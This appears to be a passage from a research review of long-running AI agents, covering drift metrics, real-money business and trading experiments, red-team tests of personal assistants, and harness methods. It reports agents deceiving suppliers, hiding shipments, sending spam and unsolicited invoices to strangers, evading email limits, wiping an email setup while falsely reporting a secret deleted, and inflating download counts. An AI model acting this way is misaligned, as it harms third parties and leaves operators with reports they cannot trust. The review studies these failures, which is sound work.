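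Comparing the runs detected as meltdowns with the runs that failed would help show whether the measure detects real breakdowns. DeepSeek V3 failed about 20% of the longest tasks, close to its 19% meltdown rate. If the same runs make up both figures, the measure has found the cause of nearly all those failures, but if most of the detected runs succeeded, it has flagged ordinary work. The meltdown rates by model are compatible with either explanation, and they are too uneven to show that meltdowns become steadily more common as tasks get longer. DeepSeek V3's rate fell from 10% to 5% between the second and third length classes before rising to 19% in the longest.

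The measure would also have missed the most famous meltdowns. Haiku needed little more than an email tool and a way to skip to the next day to send its daily threats, so the entropy of its tool calls was low. Sonnet's agent had mostly stopped calling tools by the time it declared the business dead, and o3-mini was typing out tool calls as text instead of making them. The harness in *Beyond pass@1* had separate rules for such cases. It stopped agents that repeated an identical call, and it ended a run after three reminders to an agent that replied without using a tool. But an agent that changes one word of its search each time would get past both the rules and the entropy measure.

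A reported rate of 19% is therefore best read as the share of runs with a burst of varied tool use. Some of those bursts may be breakdowns. Before using the measure, an operator would need to label some of their own runs by hand and count its false alarms, because their jobs could differ a lot in the number of tools and the normal order of work.

### Drift

Drift is a gradual loss of coherence. Chen and colleagues define coherence as the consistency of an agent's actions with a single, evolving view of the goal and the plan. A drifting agent can seem coherent in any ten-minute stretch, with the inconsistency showing only across the whole run.

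In Sonnet's second-shortest Vending-Bench run, the machine sold little because the agent hadn't understood how to stock it, but the agent blamed the location. It looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and arranged meetings with vendors about other ways to run the business. These steps would have made sense for someone opening a second site, but the agent's job was to run the machine it already had.

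To measure drift, an experimenter needs a rule that the agent can break without failing at the main task, and a way to check whether the agent follows it throughout the run. In the insurance office, this could be the rule about putting medical letters in a restricted folder, tested with 40 medical letters spread evenly over the night's 400 documents. If the agent misfiled one of the first 20 letters and nine of the last 20, it would have drifted, but if it misfiled five in each half, it would be unreliable throughout, and a shorter run wouldn't help. A second night with the rule repeated before every document would show whether the agent had forgotten the rule or had remembered it and stopped following it.

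Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, estimates the damage as a 42% fall in the success rate. This figure is a projection from a simulation, not a measurement of agents at work. Rath modelled 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, each with several cooperating agents. The agents' behaviour was patterned on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the study provides no specific evidence about open models.

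Rath scores stability from 0 to 1 by combining 12 quantities, including how similar an agent's answers stay over time, which tools it chooses and how often a human must intervene. In the simulation, workflows that scored above 0.85 succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 50.6% for those below 0.70. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions and then sped up.

Those numbers follow from the assumptions in the model. If the simulation makes errors compound, its output will show accelerating drift, and the very small p-values in the paper show only that the simulated groups differ. Some of the findings are also partly circular. Rath reports that drifting workflows needed about three times as many human interventions, but frequent intervention is one of the things that lower the stability score. Rath's distinction between kinds of drift is more useful than the percentages. An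 agent's output can move away from the original intent, a group of agents can stop coordinating, or an agent can develop an unplanned behavior, such as storing its working results in the chat history until there is no room for anything else.

### Which failures show from outside

Dramatic failures are often the easiest to detect, because useful output stops. In Sonnet's best run, one energy drink alone sold six or seven cans a day, so two days without any sales would have been a clear warning. Checking daily sales would have caught the agent that wrote to the FBI, the one that threatened its supplier and the one that typed out its tool calls, without anyone reading a message. It would also catch agents like those in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) that slept through most of a 72-hour run. Counting output doesn't help with tasks like server monitoring, where nothing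 is supposed to happen most of the time.

Waste is harder to see when it counts toward the score. In the Vending-Bench run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low instead of using what it had in the storeroom, so its stock piled up over the months. The run looked like the best one because the score counted unsold goods at their wholesale price.

Failures that improve the figure the operator is watching are the hardest to notice. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three closed models that all made healthy profits and lied to suppliers. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about a fifth less than Opus had really paid. GPT-6 Sol, whose average of $14,428 was second only to GPT-6 Astra's, kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold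 stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true one was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the figure up.

In another run, Opus 5.5 invented a supplier's prices on day 6, so the lie on day 200 doesn't necessarily reflect a long drift. The lies also didn't clearly depart from the assignment, since the instructions tell the agent that the company will judge it solely on its bank balance. Restarting the agent every week would probably not stop it from lying.

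A long run can still make such conduct more persistent. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent that reads its notes each morning can keep following a policy long after the exchange that led to it has left the context window. An operator would find the policy immediately by reading the notes, but not by checking the bank balance, which averaged $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

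## What happened when agents were left alone for days or weeks

Several groups have moved beyond simulated businesses and let agents run with real money or real accounts for between one day and seven weeks. Many of these runs used closed models, but in three of the experiments open-weight models ran for two weeks or more.

The results are easier to understand when separated by whether an agent stays active (keeps taking steps), makes progress towards its goal, and acts acceptably (does nothing its operator would have forbidden). An agent can do any one of these without the others.

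### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models an unlocked Mac mini, a bank account with $300, an email address, a Stripe account for taking payments, and 72 hours. Their only instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together, the agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails. Eleven real people visited their sites, and nobody bought anything. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their starting money, and running the models cost around another $2,800.

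Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audited public code repositories and emailed free reports to their owners. When it hit its email provider's limits, it bought a subscription to another provider and sent 113 more messages before that account was blocked. It then noticed that Stripe emails a customer whenever someone issues an invoice, and sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for audits they had not ordered and it had not done. In its reasoning, the model considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate sales action.

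Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from the forum Hacker News and advertised a résumé service to them. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Grok also found the invoice trick, but billed only $81.

Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and voided the invoices after learning what the agents were doing. In Qwen's case, it found out from people who wrote in about the spam. Neither run was therefore fully unattended, and without an operator reading the mail, the invoices would have stood. Nobody knows what the agents would have done in the remaining hours.

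Almost all of the other agents instead stalled without crashing. They chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, and Muse, from Meta, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

Qwen 3.8 is the clearest case of an open-weight model among these agents. Alibaba released 27-billion-parameter and 2.4-trillion-parameter versions, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Composite (2026) lists Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the seven, as closed. The name "Muse" is not enough to tell whether that agent's model has open weights, because Meta uses the name for several models and has released one of them, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, as Willison notes.

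Even Qwen's run may differ from what an operator would get on a private server. The hosted version of the larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, adds image input and a default context of a million tokens, according to Qwen's model card. Without image input, an agent can't read screenshots, which makes operating a desktop computer much harder.

### Closed models with the same kind of goal

Closed models have done little better, so the lack of revenue doesn't show that open models are especially bad at business. In an earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. It brought in no new revenue and raised the number of users from 61 to 66. It spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid 50 testers to try the app and encouraged them to buy it, and it changed the price six times in the last 12 hours. It did nothing for three hours because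 Chrome had used up the computer's memory and the system froze. The agent's record contains no sign that it noticed the problem.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. All 15 businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

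Claude made 11 of those sales but lost an average of $203 per business, mostly because it spent heavily on advertising. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It advertised little and even turned customers away. When agents are scored on profit and the business is losing money, an agent can improve its score by doing nothing, so Muse's 40 hours of sleep may have been better for its finances than most of what the other agents did.

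### Seven weeks of publishing small models

An agent called Horizon had a narrower goal and did much better. *Horizon Labs Report* describes how Wuhrmann, Schmotz and colleagues gave it an empty account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and asked it to earn real adoption there. It ran for seven weeks in autumn 2026 on a closed model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Horizon published 38 small models for narrow jobs, such as restoring punctuation or detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack an AI system that reads it. Users downloaded them more than 50,000 times, and the researchers found 143 code repositories that used them. The researchers had two other models examine every tool call to check whether Horizon had inflated its figures. Horizon had downloaded its own models 42 times, over six occasions.

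The agent was rarely active. It woke at about 10 a.m. each day, when Hugging Face updated its download counts, checked which models were in demand, and improved the ones that seemed worth the effort. It averaged 16 minutes of work a day, or about 13 hours over seven weeks, roughly the length of one of the coding runs that Moonshot advertises for Kimi K2.6. Horizon was idle even more of the time than Bottleneck's agents were. Daily downloads of its models kept rising while the agent worked less each week, so a rising download total late in the run is weak evidence that the agent was still working well.

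The researchers answered 13 tickets that Horizon filed and sent it seven messages, mostly in the first three days. They sent nothing after 22 October, so the agent ran without human input for about the last three weeks, though the researchers were still monitoring it. They also caused some confusion by copying Horizon's models to a second account and accidentally leaving the copies public, where the agent soon found them.

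Downloads are also a rough measure of quality. Wuhrmann and colleagues quote a study by Heimann, Taylor and Jacob in which Horizon's injection detector scored highest on tampered legal contracts. But the detector was picking up any edit to the contract, whether or not it was hostile. The agent could not have learned about that weakness from daily download counts.

*Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which an agent designs a machine-learning experiment, starts the training, reads the result and tries again. It ran for more than 30 days and completed over 500 cycles across four projects, or about four cycles per project per day. An agent spends much of such a run waiting, because a training job can take hours or days.

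Horizon shows what an agent can achieve with a narrow goal, a daily measure of its progress, and people to ask when it gets stuck. Because it ran on Opus 5.5, it can't show that an open model would do the same. Horizon did use two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, as tools to label data and write training examples.

### Three weeks of trading by an open model

The most extensive record of an open model working alone comes from DX Terminal Pro, a cryptocurrency event. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for up to 21 days. Every agent ran on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

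The job was narrow. Every four or five minutes, the harness showed the agent its balance, current prices, its recent actions and its owner's strategy, and the agent had to buy, sell or wait. It could trade only 12 tokens. Software outside the model checked each order and rejected any that was malformed, exceeded the owner's limit on trade size or spent money the account didn't have. The agent could not withdraw funds or change its own settings.

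Agents that stayed active for the full three weeks made more than 6,000 decisions each. All the agents together made 7.5 million decisions, or about 2,140 each on average, so at most about a third of them can have run the whole time. About one decision in 25 led to an action on the blockchain.

The headline result is that the blockchain carried out 99.9% of valid trades. This figure leaves out every order that the checks rejected, so it doesn't show how often the model made errors. It also doesn't measure how good the trading was, because it counts bad trades as long as they were carried out. In a separate test, better models raised the share of correctly built transactions from 87% to 96%, and the checks raised it further to 99.9%.

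Tests before the launch had exposed several kinds of bad judgement. In 57% of decisions to sell, the agent cited a rule that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". In 32.5% of decisions to wait, the agent's main reason was the 2.3% trading fee, even when prices were moving by much more. During one test, a token's price crashed while its holders were due compensation. The agents misread the event and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours.

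The team revised the prompt 24 times over about three weeks. The invented rules fell to 3% of sell decisions and the fee-led waiting to below 10%. The team then left the model, the prompt template and the checks unchanged for the whole event. The agents ran steadily on their own for three weeks, after people had spent about three weeks intensively correcting them on the same job.

Owners couldn't choose trades during the event, but they could rewrite their agent's strategy, change its settings, pause it or sell everything in an emergency. An agent whose owner rewrote its strategy halfway through was not strictly unattended, and the totals combine such agents with any that their owners ignored.

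These runs suggest that long runs don't have to collapse. If one wrong decision had been enough to end a run, an agent that got each decision right 99.9% of the time would have had a chance of about one in 400 of getting through 6,000 of them. But a bad trade only left the agent with less money, and the run continued. Losses can still build up. An agent that swapped its entire balance 30 times would lose half of it to the 2.3% fee, even if prices never moved.

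### DeepSeek in the Alpha Arena

Another open model, DeepSeek V3.1, traded without human intervention in an earlier contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the contest, which gave six models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies and let them borrow to make larger bets. It ran for about 17 days and ended on 3 November 2025. The harness prompted each model for a decision every two to three minutes, which comes to between 8,000 and 12,000 decisions per model.

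DeepSeek finished with $10,489, a small profit, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed model, won with $12,231. The four American models, also closed, lost 42% to 59% of their money.

The share of decisions that were mistakes is unknown, because a losing trade may have been reasonable and a winning one lucky. Nof1 does describe some clear mistakes from its trial runs. Several models read a list of prices backwards although the prompt stated the order. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, planned to take a 0.5% profit but set the target price too low. It identified the mismatch, then delayed and kept the position instead of selling.

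The harness limited how far such mistakes could spread, because it gave the models no history of their earlier decisions, only the state of the account and the exit plans for positions they still held. Nof1 regards this as a constraint because the models could not learn from their errors, but it also prevented a model from filling its context with its own bad reasoning. The contest therefore tested thousands of short decisions linked by an account balance, which is much easier than remembering a project for 17 days.

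### Assistants that never switch off

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses "always-on" only for agents whose later actions depend on what they stored from earlier ones. It calls agents that run continuously but reset between requests "episodic". By these definitions, DeepSeek's trader was close to episodic, while personal assistants that keep notes and manage an inbox are always-on.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break six personal assistants. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server, all connected by OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. The agents could edit any of their own files, including their instructions.

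The machines ran day and night for two weeks, but people initiated most of what the agents did. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. However, scheduled jobs often failed to start, and someone had to notice and restart them or tell the agent to check its email. This was partly due to bugs in OpenClaw, which the team upgraded during the study. Even after the upgrade, the agents did not set themselves a list of tasks and work through it unless a person told them to.

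The longest uninterrupted activity was a conversation between two of the Kimi agents. A researcher had told them to reply to each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. They were still going at least nine days later and had designed a coordination protocol. They did very little work in that time, and none that their owner had asked for. The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens, as much text as Ergo generates in two and a half minutes on Amazon's standard service.

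In another test, a researcher asked a Kimi agent to watch a file. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. When the researcher later asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly described the waste of resources but left the two programs running.

The same agent also wrongly reported success. A researcher who was not its owner had emailed it a secret and wanted the message deleted. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset the whole email account, got the researcher's approval and wiped its local email setup. It then claimed the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the software.

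A Kimi agent's answers about Hong Kong politics and censorship research repeatedly broke off with an unknown error, which Shapira and colleagues attribute to Moonshot's hosted service. Running the weights on a private machine would avoid a fault in the service, but not any reluctance trained into the model.

Shapira and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities and didn't measure how often they occur, so these cases don't give a failure rate. Most also involved people deliberately pressuring the agents. An assistant that dealt only with its owner would face fewer such situations, but any agent with a public email address can receive messages from strangers.

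### How the jobs differed

| Run | Goal | Feedback | Cost of a mistake | Meaning of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, under 72 hours | Make money by any means | Complaints, and no sales | Spam and false bills for strangers | Revenue |
| Horizon (closed), 7 weeks | Win users on one website | Daily download counts | A model that few people want | Downloads and reuse |
| Qwen3-235B traders, up to 21 days | Trade 12 tokens | Prices and balance every few minutes | Part of the balance, up to a set limit | Valid trades that settle |
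| DeepSeek V3.1, 17 days | Trade six cryptocurrencies | Prices and balance every few minutes | Losses enlarged by borrowing | Final balance |
| Kimi K2.5 assistants, 2 weeks | Help with whatever comes up | Messages, some of them hostile | Lost email, leaked private data | No fixed measure |

The agents with broad goals did worst, but the agents also differed in other ways. Horizon had a free service that people wanted, no need to charge for it, and a better model than most of the others. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the same model a broad goal and a narrow one.

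Frequent feedback was not enough on its own. The traders saw new prices every few minutes, but a price rise after a purchase doesn't show that the purchase was wise. Horizon received download counts only once a day, but these were more useful because it could see from them which of its models people wanted.

Swapping the definitions of success would also change the results. Horizon earned no money and would have cost around $1,030 at API prices, so it would have failed Bottleneck's test. Qwen 3.8's invoices were a success by the standard that gave the Qwen traders 99.9%, because they were valid and Stripe sent them.

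### How much one run can prove

ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* (2025) reported that DeepSeek V3.1 had turned its $10,000 into $22,031 nine days into Alpha Arena. If the contest had ended that day, the result would have looked like strong evidence that an open model could trade profitably alone. Over the following week, the agent lost more than half of that balance. Its final profit of about 5% is no better as an estimate of its skill, because two of the six models finished with a profit, the number expected if each had only a one-in-three chance of doing so.

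The same model can get very different results from one run to the next. In Andon Labs' test, the five businesses that Claude ran under the same rules lost between $95 and $503, and Gemini's lost between $130 and $311. Claude lost less on average, but if Andon Labs had run only one business per model, picked at random from these, Gemini would have come out ahead 28% of the time.

Each model had only one run in Bottleneck's 72-hour test, Horizon and Alpha Arena. Like the developers' showcase runs, these tests show what can happen but not how often it happens.

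The 3,505 trading agents are a much larger sample for judging settlement. Thousands of agents on an open model kept producing valid orders, which one lucky run could not explain. An operator would learn less from their trading results, because all the agents used the same model and traded the same 12 tokens over the same three weeks. Barton and colleagues found that they tended to move as a herd. When thousands of agents misread the same event, as they did in the test with the 4,938 sell orders, the result is closer to one mistake than to thousands of independent trials.

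## Whether memory, checks and restarts make up for the model's errors

In many of the successful long runs, the software around the model, called the harness, caught some of the model's mistakes. The trading harness rejected malformed orders, and the harness in the three-hour terminal tests made agents continue when they wrongly reported that they had finished. If the harness accounts for most of the success, an operator could keep a mediocre open model running for weeks by building a better harness; otherwise, the operator has to wait for a better model. Chen and colleagues list separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

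### Keeping notes

*Beyond pass@1* ran its ten open models in a second harness that had a notepad. The agent could save a note with a tool call, and the harness included all saved notes in every later prompt. The table gives the average partial credit on tasks that take a person more than half an hour.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
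| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

No model gained from the notes. The researchers count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but they count a loss of 0.03 as harm for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B and as no effect for DeepSeek V3. Only the first four losses are clearly larger than that. The smaller ones may be noise, since the results varied considerably between a preliminary trial and the full study. In the trial, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.13 and Mistral Nemo gained 0.05.

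The notepad also had little chance to help. With input capped at 120,000 tokens, the model could usually still read its whole history, which already contained what was in the notes. Each note also used up a step, and the harness sent it again at every later step. Ten notes of 100 tokens, sent again on 40 later steps, use 40,000 tokens, a third of the limit. The study is good evidence that unnecessary notes are a burden when steps and tokens are scarce. It doesn't test notes in a run that has outgrown its context window, where they may be the only record left.

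### Shortening the history

When an agent's history no longer fits in the model's context window, the harness has to cut it. Mittal tested a simple way to do this by having models perform the same series of operations with either their full history or only the current state and the most recent turns.

As the number of operations grew, success fell faster with the shortened history than with the full one. Each doubling in operations cut the odds of success by half with the shortened history and by about a third with the full history (drops of 0.69 and 0.44 in the log odds). A model that succeeded 80% of the time with 2 operations would succeed 20% of the time with 32 operations if its history were shortened, and 41% of the time if it had the full history.

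Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the amount of text. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because cutting the history also removed information that a model could have used to notice a mistake. That loss could hide any benefit from having less to read. There was also little to gain from cutting, since 32 short instructions fill only a small part of a context window.

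Mittal's harness cut the history mechanically, but newer open models can summarise it themselves, and some have been trained to do so. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained two such models from Z.ai. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context window remained, the harness prompted the model to summarise the goal, the finished work, the important results, any unresolved errors and the likely next steps. The model then continued with only its standing instructions, the summary and the last two steps.

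Training used reinforcement learning, which has a model make many attempts and strengthens whatever led to success. If an attempt solved the task, both its actions and its summaries were rewarded. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on a 200-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs.

| Extra training | Summaries in the test | GLM-4.7-Flash: bugs | GLM-4.7-Flash: terminal | GLM-4.5-Air: bugs | GLM-4.5-Air: terminal |
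|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| None | Yes | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary | No | 52.5 | 16.9 | 58.3 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With summaries, rewarding only actions | Yes | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| With summaries, rewarding both | Yes | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Without training that rewarded both actions and summaries, summaries helped GLM-4.5-Air but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on bugs by 4.3 points after ordinary reinforcement learning. With that training, each model got its best score on both tests. So Mittal's result doesn't hold for all newer models, at least on coding tasks that need only a few summaries.

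Even one summary per run can make a big difference to how many bugs an agent fixes. Li and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash work on the bugs and varied which model wrote the summaries. It fixed 55.5% of the bugs with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with those by Qwen3-30B-A3B. The average run contained only about one summary.

The gains depended on using the model the way it had been trained to work. When the researchers gave the trained GLM-4.5-Air a context window twice as large and no summaries, its score on bugs fell from 66.4% to 61.8%. The improvement therefore should not be credited to the model or the harness alone. Z.ai has since used the method in training GLM-5.2.

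These runs contained at most three summaries, whereas an agent that works for weeks may need hundreds. *RECAP* (2026) points out that each new summary also has to cover the previous one. If each summary has a 98% chance of preserving a particular fact, the fact has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 of them. *RECAP* also notes that the effect of any single summary depends on many later actions and summaries. This makes it hard to tell during training which summary caused a failure.

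The setup Li and colleagues describe keeps the standing instructions word for word but keeps the user's original request only in summaries. The insurance office should therefore put its rule about medical letters in the standing instructions.

### Voting on small steps

A harness can split a job so finely that no call to the model needs memory, rather than helping one agent remember more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

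Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The harness asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If the model is right with probability r, the votes are independent and all the wrong votes agree (the worst case), the chance of accepting the right move is

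P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − r)/r)^k)

The chance of completing n moves without an error is then P^n. With r = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong step | Chance of 1,600 correct steps | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 85% | Practically zero |
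| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.8% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | Over 99.9% | 98.9% |

Voting on a step until one answer leads by 4 votes takes just over four model calls on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a job a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step.

The harness also threw out replies that were too long or had the wrong format. The error rate was about one in 1,000 for short replies but around one in ten for replies longer than about 700 tokens. Rejecting them made it less likely that two votes would be wrong on the same step.

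With a lead of 3, the system made every move correctly. It ran on a small closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the full run isn't direct evidence about open models. However, Meyerson and colleagues had first estimated error rates and costs for several models, and the open gpt-oss-20b had the lowest projected cost. They chose the closed model because OpenAI's service was more reliable than together.ai's, which hosts open models.

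The method requires someone to divide the job into steps that each need only a little information from the previous one. The right answer must also be more likely than any wrong answer, and right answers must match so that the harness can count them. Choosing a folder for a letter meets these conditions well, but debugging usually doesn't, if only because two good fixes rarely have the same text. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five attempts raised success on a set of short programming problems by only 2 points, partly because correct programs can look so different.

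### Errors that voting cannot remove

Voting corrects occasional slips, but it makes errors more likely on steps the model usually gets wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, a harness that requires a lead of 3 votes will accept the right answer only 23% of the time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line. They again split the task into single moves, supplied the strategy and required a lead of 3. The table compares this method's success rates with those of one that looks ahead. The open model is Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

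| Moves needed | Qwen, voting | Qwen, looking ahead | GPT-5.2, voting | GPT-5.2, looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Not reported | Not reported | 20% | 100% |
| 224 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 255 | 94% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| 288 | 0% | 60% | 96% | 100% |
| 323 | Not reported | Not reported | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2 always failed when a puzzle took 255 moves but nearly always succeeded when it took 288, so length can't explain the failures. Some puzzles contained positions the model consistently misjudged, and one of them was enough to ruin the run. Voting got an agent through a million easy moves in one puzzle but failed within 300 moves in another.

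The better method looks ahead only when the votes for the next move disagree. The model then predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the harness counts the votes for the next move. A bad move often leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. But if all the votes agree on the same wrong move, the harness accepts it without looking ahead.

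Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different positions, so a mixed group of models might do better than copies of one. Li and Hai's *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) suggests that the gain would be modest. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, 20 of them open, on whether factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to tricky questions were correct.

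Repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 between their errors, and a majority of three was barely better than a single vote. Between open models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if each model is right 80% of the time and their errors have that correlation, a majority vote would be wrong about 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of models, compared with 20% for one model alone.

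In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, GPT-4.1 mini attempted the same 10,000 moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. Its few errors were one-off slips, whereas an error that comes from a mistaken assumption will usually recur. The vending agents' mistake about delivery dates looks more like a mistaken assumption, so voting would probably not have removed it.

### What could have stopped 95 failed runs

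Most real jobs don't divide into a million identical moves, so an operator has to decide where to put a smaller number of checks. Wang and colleagues also classified the errors that caused their 95 failed runs. In 42% of those runs, an agent made a bad decision even though it had the information to make a good one. In 26%, it made something up, for instance by passing a placeholder to a tool as if it were a real password. In 11%, it misread or ignored a result.

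They then had Claude judge which checks would have noticed each error and been able to act on it.

| Check | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| A written definition of the task, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking a belief against the real files or websites before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
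| Human review | 33% |
| Tests of the output | 21% |

These are judgements about what might have helped, since nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. The separate judge comes first because the record so often contained evidence that the agents had ignored. But Li and Hai's results suggest that a judge built on the same model may make the same mistakes as the agent. An operator who uses one open model for the work should probably use a different one as the judge, or a check that needs no model.

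Agents could also notice a problem and still fail to fix it. In one of the systems, the coordinating agent often detected that the group was going in circles and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but not the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

Restoring a saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it after being restored.

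### Starting again

The simplest remedy is to discard a failed run and start a new one. If an agent has a 30% chance of success on every task, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Restarts help much less if the 30% is an average over a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

| Where the 30% average comes from | At least one success in five runs |
|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 83% |
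| 60% on half of the tasks, 0% on the others | 49% |
| 100% on three tasks in ten, 0% on the others | 30% |

In the LessWrong post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, the author initially calculated from METR's data that Chinese open models could match most of the leading American models of the time if they were run twice. After a reader objected, the author checked the results task by task and found that Kimi K2 almost always failed beyond a certain task length, while the American models sometimes succeeded. The author still expects restarts to help on tasks that a model can sometimes do.

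Kimi K2.6's results on Claw Eval also suggest a mixture of easier and harder tasks. The model failed all three tries on 19.1% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, a model that succeeded three times in a row as often as K2.6 did would have failed all three tries on only 0.3% of them.

Restarts also require a way to recognise success. If a check accepts every good result but also lets through one bad result in ten, about 81% of the results that pass will be good when the agent succeeds in 30% of its runs, but only about 34% when it succeeds in 5%. A weaker agent therefore needs a check that lets through fewer bad results.

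Failed runs can leave damage, too. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A restart would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

Repeating an action can do more harm than getting a name wrong. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, a restarted agent may pay again. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, LIMBO, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request carried a unique key that let the receiving service recognise a repeat. The harness should tie the key to the invoice rather than to the request's wording, because the model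 may word the second request differently.

Restarting only the part that failed wastes less work. *Beyond pass@1* recommends splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. It estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on the shortest. That estimate can't be right if all the parts have to succeed. A task split into four parts would then have a 0.929^4, or about 74%, chance of success, which is lower than the 79.8% for attempting it in one go.

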